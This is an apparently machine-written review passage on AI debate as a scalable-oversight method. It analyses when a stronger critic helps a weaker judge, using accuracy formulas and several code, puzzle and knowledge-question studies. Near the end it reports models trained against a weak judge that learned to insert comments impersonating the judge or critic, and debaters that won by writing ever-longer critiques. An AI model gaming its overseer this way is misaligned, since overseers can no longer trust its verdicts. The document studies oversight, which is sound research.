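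*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. Debate would be more useful if one could tell in advance which questions it would help with. The study tried to predict this using only the models' first three votes, which could identify questions where debate was safe but not those where it was useful.

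*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites work in which debate or other ways of combining answers did better than repeated sampling at some budgets and worse at others. In Qian's own experiments, models discussed 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. Between 92% and 97% of the time, a model ended with the option it had started with, even though in some turns it was told to challenge the other side's position. This shows that models can exchange a lot of criticism without changing their answers, but it can't show whether debate improves accuracy.

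On Young's theory, models with different training should have more to gain from debating than copies of one model. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models, again comparing debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each model. Debate did about one point worse than voting. Pooling the models' knowledge did help, as Young's theory would suggest, and on some knowledge tasks a team of weaker models beat its best member by more than 10 points. But the models didn't have to debate to get this benefit, since the average gain in those cases was 16.4 points with voting and 13.5 with debate. Larger teams did about equally well with either method.

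These experiments don't test a weak judge with stronger debaters, but they suggest a tougher baseline for studies that do, in which the judge votes over several of its own answers. A debate followed by a judgement uses far more computation than a single answer from the judge, so some of any debate advantage could come from the extra computation. The voting baseline would help to rule this out. Debate could still help where voting doesn't. A judge who never learned the year of the treaty won't learn it by answering nine times, and one who can't divide reliably may never find that 89 goes into 8,633. A stronger debater could supply the year or the factor, but the judge could confirm only the factor.

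## How the judge's own reasoning limits the gain

A judge who could confirm a factor with one multiplication may still get the multiplication wrong. A judge who started with the right answer may also give it up after reading a persuasive case for the other one. The debate advantage is the balance between the errors a debate corrects and the right answers it overturns. If a judge answering alone is right with probability q, then:

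debate advantage = (1 − q) × fix rate − q × break rate

Suppose the fix rate is 30% and the break rate is 5%. These rates are only illustrative. A judge who is right half the time gains 12.5 points:

0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

A judge who is right 85% of the time gains a quarter of a point:

0.15 × 0.30 − 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Both judges respond to debates in the same way, but the second has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. Setting the advantage to zero gives the break-even condition:

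fix rate / break rate = q / (1 − q)

| Judge's accuracy alone | Break-even ratio of fix rate to break rate | Advantage with a 30% fix rate and a 5% break rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +12.5 points |
| 70% | 2.3 | +5.5 points |
| 85% | 5.7 | +0.25 points |
| 90% | 9 | −1.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | −3.25 points |

Measured rates can be much less favourable. Among the 324 people who read debates in the study by Carro and colleagues, the fix rate was about 35% and the break rate about 16%. They gained ten points because their accuracy started near 50%, but a judge with the same rates who started at 69% would have gained nothing. Claude Sonnet 4, which lost six points in that study, had a fix rate of about 18% and a break rate of about 10%. It would have gained nearly four points if it had started at 50%.

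These projections assume that the rates stay the same as q changes, but they probably don't. A judge that knows a subject well should be harder to talk out of a right answer, which lowers the break rate. But its remaining mistakes will tend to be on the hardest questions, which lowers the fix rate too.

### How much room the benchmarks leave

High starting accuracy also makes a gain hard to detect. With the illustrative rates, an experiment would need about 40 questions for the 12.5-point gain to be statistically significant, but more than 50,000 for the quarter-point gain.

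MMLU and GPQA now leave much less room for improvement than they did in the early trials. Elasky and colleagues say that current models succeed at tasks including broad knowledge questions and graduate-level science, and that only the hardest benchmarks of automatically checkable questions still separate them. When they looked for datasets for their own debate experiments, their models already scored as high as the answer labels allowed on four logic and programming benchmarks, according to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about that project.

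Cutting questions from four options to two leaves even less room for debate to improve accuracy, because more guesses succeed. A judge who scores 90% with four options, guessing whenever it doesn't know the answer, would score about 93% with two. Even a perfect debate could then add only about 7 points.

Some of those remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual check of a subset of MMLU that found a non-negligible share of questions were faulty and that correcting them automatically was difficult. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong and a judge gave the same wrong answer on half of those questions, the other half would be wrongly counted as the judge's errors. They would make up a quarter of the apparent errors for a judge who scored 90%, and half for a judge who scored 95%.

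An error in the answer key also spoils the debate. If one of a question's four options is true and the experimenter keeps the wrongly keyed answer and one other at random, the true answer is kept only one time in three. Otherwise both debaters have to defend something false. When the true answer is kept and the debate persuades the judge to switch to it, the experimenter records that the debate overturned a right answer.

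Lack of room to improve can't explain all the disappointing results, though. GPT-4 scored below 40% on GPQA in Khan and colleagues' trial, which would be about 60% with two options instead of four. At that accuracy, the illustrative rates would give a gain of 9 points, but debate didn't help. By contrast, GPT-5.2 started at 85% in Carro and colleagues' study and still gained more than five points, so its fix rate must have been at least 37%. Judges with similar room to improve can therefore gain very different amounts, depending on what they do with the arguments.

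### Where the judge went wrong

To study the judge's reasoning, Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates on closed questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Half came from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented premises, and half from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite a common false answer.

In 11 of the 12 logic failures, the judge made a logical error. In the other, the debater with the right answer argued badly. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge didn't use that criticism.

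Debates about these puzzles should be among the easiest to judge. The question might state that Fae is a cat and that every cat is a carnivore, and the faulty reasoning might contain the line "Fae is not a cat". A debater can point to that line and to the premise it contradicts. The judge needs no outside knowledge to see who is right, so the judge's failures are hard to blame on missing evidence or poor debaters.

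The TruthfulQA failures were more varied:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer read it in a way that supported that answer | 6 |
| The debater with the right answer argued badly | 2 |
| The judge was inattentive and followed a debater who drew it to only part of the question | 2 |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 |
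| Nobody could have settled the dispute without a verified outside source | 1 |

Only three of these 12 failures clearly come from the judge's reasoning or attention. The six ambiguous questions are a different problem, which debate can make worse. A judge answering alone will probably take such a question in its ordinary sense, whereas a debater with the wrong answer has an incentive to propose another reading. A stronger judge might reject that reading, but wording the question better might also prevent the problem.

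Kenton and colleagues looked only at failures, so we don't know how often pointing out a flaw led the judge to the right answer. They also chose their strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters. The logic failures show that a judge can read a correct objection and still decide wrongly, but we can't tell from them how much this reduces the advantage of debate for a weaker judge.

### Is judging easier than answering?

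Research on using weak models to supervise strong ones assumes that it is easier to recognise or criticise a correct answer than to produce one, as Khan and colleagues note. In the usual debate experiment, direct answering already benefits from this, because the judge only has to recognise the right answer out of two options. Debate adds a second task, recognising which of two arguments is sound.

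Judging a debate may draw on the same ability as answering the question. Suppose a judge gets a chemistry question wrong because it believes a false rule about which salts dissolve in water. One debater states the true rule, and the other defends the false one. The judge now has to choose between the rules, and the false belief that led it to the wrong answer also leads it to the wrong verdict. If all of a judge's mistakes were like this, debate would correct almost none of them.

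The argument doesn't always hold, because a judge can sometimes check a step it would not have found, such as a factor of 8,633. But finding a bad step may not settle the question, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem in their 2026 training experiments, where a critic, Bob, attacked Alice's solution to a maths problem and the judge had to decide whether her final answer was correct. If Bob exposes a real gap in her working, the judge still doesn't know whether her answer is correct. It may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming the gap. The judge solved only about 66% of the problems on its own.

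A side experiment in the same paper gives the most direct evidence that the judge can be the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues stopped training Alice and used the known answers to train only Bob. In one version, they rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, but he had difficulty getting the judge to accept the truth and improved only slowly.

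Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have held too firmly to its first assessment, or that its verdicts may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from. They didn't examine the transcripts, and the two rewards aren't directly comparable. The second task is also harder in itself, since Bob has to both work out the truth and explain it. Still, the judge was hard to convince even though nothing was hidden and the adviser had no reason to mislead.

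### The pattern across judges

If judging and answering were the same ability, no judge would gain from debate, however strong the debaters. The 2024 comparison doesn't quite fit this, because GPT-3.5 gained slightly as a judge. The weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters both lost accuracy.

A more moderate version of the argument fits better. A judge benefits from debate only if it makes mistakes that the debaters can correct and can tell good corrections from bad ones. Gemma 7B probably couldn't tell them apart, and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have made many of the same errors as the debaters.

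This explanation is plausible, but four judges are too few to establish it. In later work, general ability doesn't reliably predict the result either. On code and logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that the result depended on how well the critic could classify answers compared with the judge, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports debates on TruthfulQA between models of varying general ability, using a set-up based on Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study. Judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' performance stayed constant. We would expect this if the judge's reasoning limits the gain from debate. But a more able judge also knows more of the answers, so its score would rise even if it never read the debate.

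Hidden stories avoid this confusion, because a judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess without a debate. When Khan and colleagues gave several judges the same debates about hidden stories, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate on every set. The judges had little prior knowledge to use, so most of the difference in accuracy must come from how well each one weighed the arguments. This experiment can't show whether that ability is separate from the ability to answer questions.

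Adding more copies of a judge doesn't remove its limits. Carro and colleagues had panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read debates and vote, with a true or false general belief planted in each copy. The panels were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, not a significant difference. Discussing the debate afterwards raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, but changed it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were identical. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less able to correct one another. Because the beliefs were planted, these exact figures are a poor guide to ordinary judging.

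### Do judges ignore the debate?

Kenton and colleagues suggested another problem, that a weak judge who reasons for itself may follow its own reasoning instead of the stronger debaters' better reasoning. They proposed this to explain a surprising result in their 2024 study. They normally told the judge to give only its answer, but in one variation they asked it to explain its reasoning first, including the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments. This chain-of-thought prompt either made the judge less accurate or had no significant effect.

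The result has other possible explanations. Kenton and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same harm when language models evaluated text, so the problem may not be specific to debate. A weak model may reason badly about which of two texts is better. In the 2026 training experiments, however, reasoning seemed to help the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, and it was much easier to mislead than the standard judge. Those experiments used maths problems and a newer model, so careful reasoning may have been more useful there than it was for the judges of 2024.

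The pattern of losses also argues against disregard as the main explanation. Suppose a judge follows the transcript in a share w of debates and otherwise keeps its own answer. If the transcript points it to the right answer with probability d, regardless of whether its own answer was right, the fix rate is w × d and the break rate is w × (1 − d). Substituting these into the formula gives:

debate advantage = w × (d − q)

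A judge who ignores every debate has w = 0 and an advantage of zero, so ignoring debates can shrink a gain but can't cause a loss. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both lost accuracy, so the debates must have influenced them, and both models would have done better without that influence. Ignoring debates could still explain why Gemini 1.0 Pro gained so little.

Models often defer too much rather than too little, and a judge that resists a correct argument can still be swayed by a long one. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they trained it as a judge, agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. In the 2026 training experiments, early versions of Bob with no word limit learned to write longer and longer critiques, until they won on almost every problem, whatever the quality of Alice's solution.

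Kenton and colleagues solved the problem of the judge favoring long arguments by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also restricts what an honest debater can tell the judge. Bob may not have enough space to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation would help.

Disregard for the debaters' arguments may matter more when the judges are people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than those who were more confident. We would expect this if confident judges pay less attention to the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

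### Training judges for the task

Kenton and colleagues' other explanation was that models have been trained far more to answer questions than to judge debates. If so, direct answering has an unfair advantage in these comparisons, and some training in judging should reduce it.

The idea of training the judge is older than this explanation. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a form of debate in which the judge trains extensively on questions with known answers, with a fixed group of debaters. The judge and debaters would learn together which rules of argument lead to accurate verdicts. The judges in the 2024 comparison had no such training, only a prompt explaining the task.

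Arnesen and colleagues show that such training can improve a judge. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies about hidden stories to match human judges' verdicts and confidence ratings. About one in ten of those verdicts was wrong. On new transcripts, the trained judge was more accurate than the original model for both debate and consultancy. The original had been overconfident, and training also improved its calibration, bringing its stated confidence closer to how often it was right.

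But the trained judge still made little use of rebuttals. It was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after double consultancy, which has no rebuttals. It was as accurate after one-round debates as after two-round ones. Arnesen and colleagues can't tell whether the debaters failed to rebut each other properly or the judge failed to benefit when they did. Either way, training doesn't seem to have fixed the problem seen in the logic puzzles, where the judge overlooked correct objections.

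Those judges also depended on quotations from a story they couldn't read. For closed questions, the best evidence is still George's experiment, in which GPT-3.5 did better when trained to judge debates than when trained to answer the same questions directly. Without the direct-answer baseline, a researcher could mistake better knowledge of the subject for better judging.

The same concern applies to training a judge on the debaters' own work. Kenton and colleagues report that Lang, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data from strong debaters. This could make the supervisor more capable, but it also gives the supervised models some influence over what their supervisor learns. Kenton and colleagues kept their own judge fixed throughout training because they wanted a judge they could trust and wanted any improvement in its verdicts to come from the debate.

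If lack of practice is the main obstacle, a trained judge should start acting on correct objections like those in the logic puzzles, and George's result should hold for newer judges on harder questions. Training should help much less when a judge has to choose between two dates, since it can't learn when the treaty was signed by practicing on other debates.

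## Code and logic tasks where a critic helped a judge who saw everything

In most debate experiments, the judge chooses between two answers. Elasky and colleagues instead asked the judge whether a single proposed answer to a problem was right. In three of five pairs of models, a stronger model's criticism made the judge much more accurate, even though the judge saw everything the critic saw.

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves the problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the problem and the answer and decides for itself whether to agree. The two then debate for two rounds, taking their turns simultaneously, and neither may change its position. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the whole exchange.

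Because the critic is free to agree, no model has to defend an answer it would mark as wrong. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an earlier project in which people who couldn't program judged debates about what a program would output. The team dropped it mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue well enough when assigned the wrong answer to an easy question.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+, where a program is right if it passes hidden tests. They also used the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly.

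### The gain over consultancy

They score the judge by macro-F1, because a judge can achieve a respectable accuracy just by accepting everything. The score treats right and wrong answers as two classes. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

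Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and right answers. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge accepts every answer, the judge's accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.76 for right answers but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. The last column shows the difference in macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

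| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

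The three large gains are statistically significant. The two small differences are not, and the samples were big enough that a 5-point gain would probably have shown up.

A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject equally often, regardless of skill. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting half of them and about 0.40 by accepting 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more often, so it could score worse than debate even if it were just as informative. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed debate beating consultancy by 10.8 points with Gemini, 10.9 with Opus and 7.6 with the larger Qwen pair, so the choice of score explains little of the result.

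### Against a judge who sees only the problem and the answer

A judge who sees only the problem and the proposed answer is a fairer baseline than consultancy and the closest equivalent of direct answering for this task. Elasky and colleagues ran this baseline and called it "opening-only consultancy". The accuracies below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong verdicts. The critic's accuracy is how often it was right to agree or disagree.

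| Debater and judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after debate | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 75.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% | +15.9 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% | +17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 78.3% | 89.4% | 87.9% | +9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | +2.7 |

The gain survives the comparison in all three pairings. These are among the largest debate advantages in any experiment with shared inputs.

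The type of error that debate corrected depends on the baseline. Compared with consultancy, nearly all the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, the judge accepted a wrong answer on 18.3% of puzzles after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. That rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pair. The rate at which judges rejected right answers changed by less than 3 points. This pattern is useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards bad work.

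But consultancy had itself made two of these judges more willing to accept wrong answers. Judging alone, Opus 4.5 mostly erred by rejecting right answers, which it did on 21.0% of the puzzles. After debate that fell to 0.8%, while its acceptances of wrong answers rose slightly from 16.0% to 18.5%. For this judge, the critic mainly helped by confirming right answers that the judge couldn't work out for itself.

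Elasky and colleagues also tested whether more text from the stronger model would help without a critic. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller Qwen pair and raised it by 2.1 points for the larger one, a gain that was not significant. They did not test a tougher baseline, in which the judge votes over several of its own verdicts.

The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. The standard prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through the program with a test input. Without these and similar instructions, Qwen3.5-35B improved from 0.661 to 0.746 when judging alone, but its score after debate hardly changed. The benefit of showing the judge the critic's opening speech along with the answer fell from 18.5 points to 10.1. The sceptical instructions may have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one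 debate, it rejected a program that both debaters correctly considered sound, because of an error that the previous line of code prevented.

With the simpler prompt, gpt-oss-20B did worse in every format and still gained nothing from debate, so a simpler prompt isn't always better. Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the ARC-AGI-2 runs with that prompt, so the gains in those runs could also be smaller under different instructions.

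Debate helped less on other tasks. In June 2026, the researchers added olympiad maths problems and three model pairings. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in all three pairings, significantly so in two, but consultancy had lowered their macro-F1 by 7 to 11 points compared with judging alone. Against that same baseline, debate raised macro-F1 by 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pair, left it about level for gpt-oss and lowered it by 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair. A critic may help less in maths because the models often reached right answers through faulty steps.

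Earlier trials had mostly failed. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either method.

The researchers traced part of the problem to faulty tests in one of the datasets, BigCodeBench. One task asks for a date range that includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test only accepts nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, but the programs failed the test. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Dropping such data was reasonable, but the positive results therefore come from tasks the researchers selected for their difficulty and reliable tests.

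### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The accuracy figures support the idea that debate needs a critic who is better than the judge. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone. The gpt-oss critic was 3.5 points less accurate than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 1.5 points more accurate.

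In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems and classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. Two pairings still failed, and in both the judge could classify the answers about as well as the debater could.

As expected, the critic helped less when the larger Qwen debaters had a stronger judge. With Qwen3.5-122B as both critic and judge, the judge alone scored 0.801, and the critic's opening speech added 4.6 points, compared with 18.5 with the weaker judge. A critic no more capable than the judge can apparently still help a little by examining the answer separately.

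The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether each judge did its own checking, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table shows how often judges did so when their verdicts were correct.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
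| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after debate. Its overall accuracy barely changed, so it seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking, with about the same reliability.

High checking rates don't prove that checking caused the gains in the other pairings. After debate, those judges' accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's, as it would have been if they had copied the critic. The later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the judge's behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify.

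In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge who always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so this one kept some independence. Part of the drop may reflect question difficulty, since the critic is more likely to be wrong on harder questions. Still, using the critic's opinion as the verdict would have been right about as often as using the judge's.

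The five pairings can't show whether both conditions are needed, because both were met in three pairings and both were unmet in two. The lack of a better critic could by itself explain the two failures. Every judge also came from the same model family as its critic, which may help the judge follow the criticism but may also make both miss the same errors. The checking rates rely on labels from a single AI reviewer, which the researchers had not yet compared with a person's.

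### What happened in individual debates

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. A node's subtree contains the node itself and everything below it. The sum is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the others has one, so the minimum is:

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

For three nodes, the minimum is 5. But the proposer's program rejected only values of s below n or above the maximum, so given n = 3 and s = 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree whose sum was 5.

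Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the tree had the wrong sum, and rejected the program.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge following up the critic's objection, but their full transcript shows that the critic had agreed with the proposer. In the working printed with its first speech, the critic derived the correct minimum and noticed that the program would wrongly accept n = 2 and s = 2. It kept defending the program because it was instructed not to change its position. If the judge could read that working, it may have been alerted to the error, but it built the n = 3 counterexample itself and marked both the proposer and the critic wrong.

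Their example from ARC-AGI-2 is similar. The Opus proposer had copied a 10 × 10 input into two opposite corners of a 20 × 20 output. The critic noticed that a training example of the same size had no second copy, but dismissed its own objection and agreed with the answer. The judge took up the objection, checked it against the five training examples and rejected the answer.

These two judges did more than copy the critic, since they rejected answers it had endorsed. But neither example shows a critic persuading a judge that an answer was wrong, and the judges might have found the same errors on a second attempt without a critic.

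In the researchers' gpt-oss example, the judge ignored the critic's objection. The program sets m to 1, doubles m for as long as it is less than n, and prints 4 × m. When n = 0, the doubling never starts, so the program prints 4, but the right output is 1. The critic pointed to n = 0, although it wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge could have checked the output by following three lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table that included a special rule for n = 0, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

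### One critique or a full debate

Judges did as well with just the critic's opening speech as with the full debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the two formats led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems.

| Debater and judge | Macro-F1, critic's opening only | Macro-F1, full debate | Cost per problem, opening only | Cost per problem, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.896 | 0.906 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
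| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.761 | 0.773 | $0.76 | $1.55 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.846 | 0.833 | $0.021 | $0.059 |

Rebuttals had more influence on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, but did not make it noticeably more accurate. They changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance.

This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that one round of debate did as well as three. It also suggests that the judges benefited from a second opinion rather than from the exchange of objections that Irving and colleagues had in mind. The reader who questioned macro-F1 similarly wrote that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial.

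Another 2026 experiment, *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, sampled several solutions to each question and several critiques of each solution, then used the judge's ratings to find the strongest choice for each side. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

Rebuttals and adversarial critics might still matter in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported that training with an adversarial critic reduced exploitation of a weaker judge on maths problems. Without a critic, the model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or the critic, until almost every solution contained them, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The study did not measure how much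 a critic improves a single verdict.

### What carries over to knowledge questions

On a factual question, a stronger critic would often spot wrong answers better than the judge would, but the judge would find the critic's claims harder to check, as with the year of the treaty.

Elasky and colleagues' results hint that critics object to right answers more often when their objections are harder to check. Critics did so on 1% to 2% of the puzzles but on 3% to 11% of the programming problems. The researchers suggest that a false rule for a puzzle visibly conflicts with the worked examples, while a false account of a program can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run it. One critic left a subtraction out of its trace of a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Different models worked on the two tasks, which may account for some of the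 difference. But if the researchers are right, a judge should find invented facts even harder to catch.

A judge could still gain on knowledge questions by trusting the critic, much as weaker judges trusted the consultant in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 test of open consultancy. If the critic is right 90% of the time and the judge 75%, the judge can gain 15 percentage points in accuracy by copying the critic's answers without checking them.

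Trusting the critic works only while the critic is honest. The critics in this experiment had no reason to mislead the judge, because the proposer and the critic both won if the answer was right and the critic agreed with it.

With two assigned debaters, one always argues for a wrong answer, so the judge can't gain by trusting whoever speaks. Elasky and colleagues say their conditions don't translate cleanly to that format, and they leave open whether the gains extend to tasks whose answers a program can't check.
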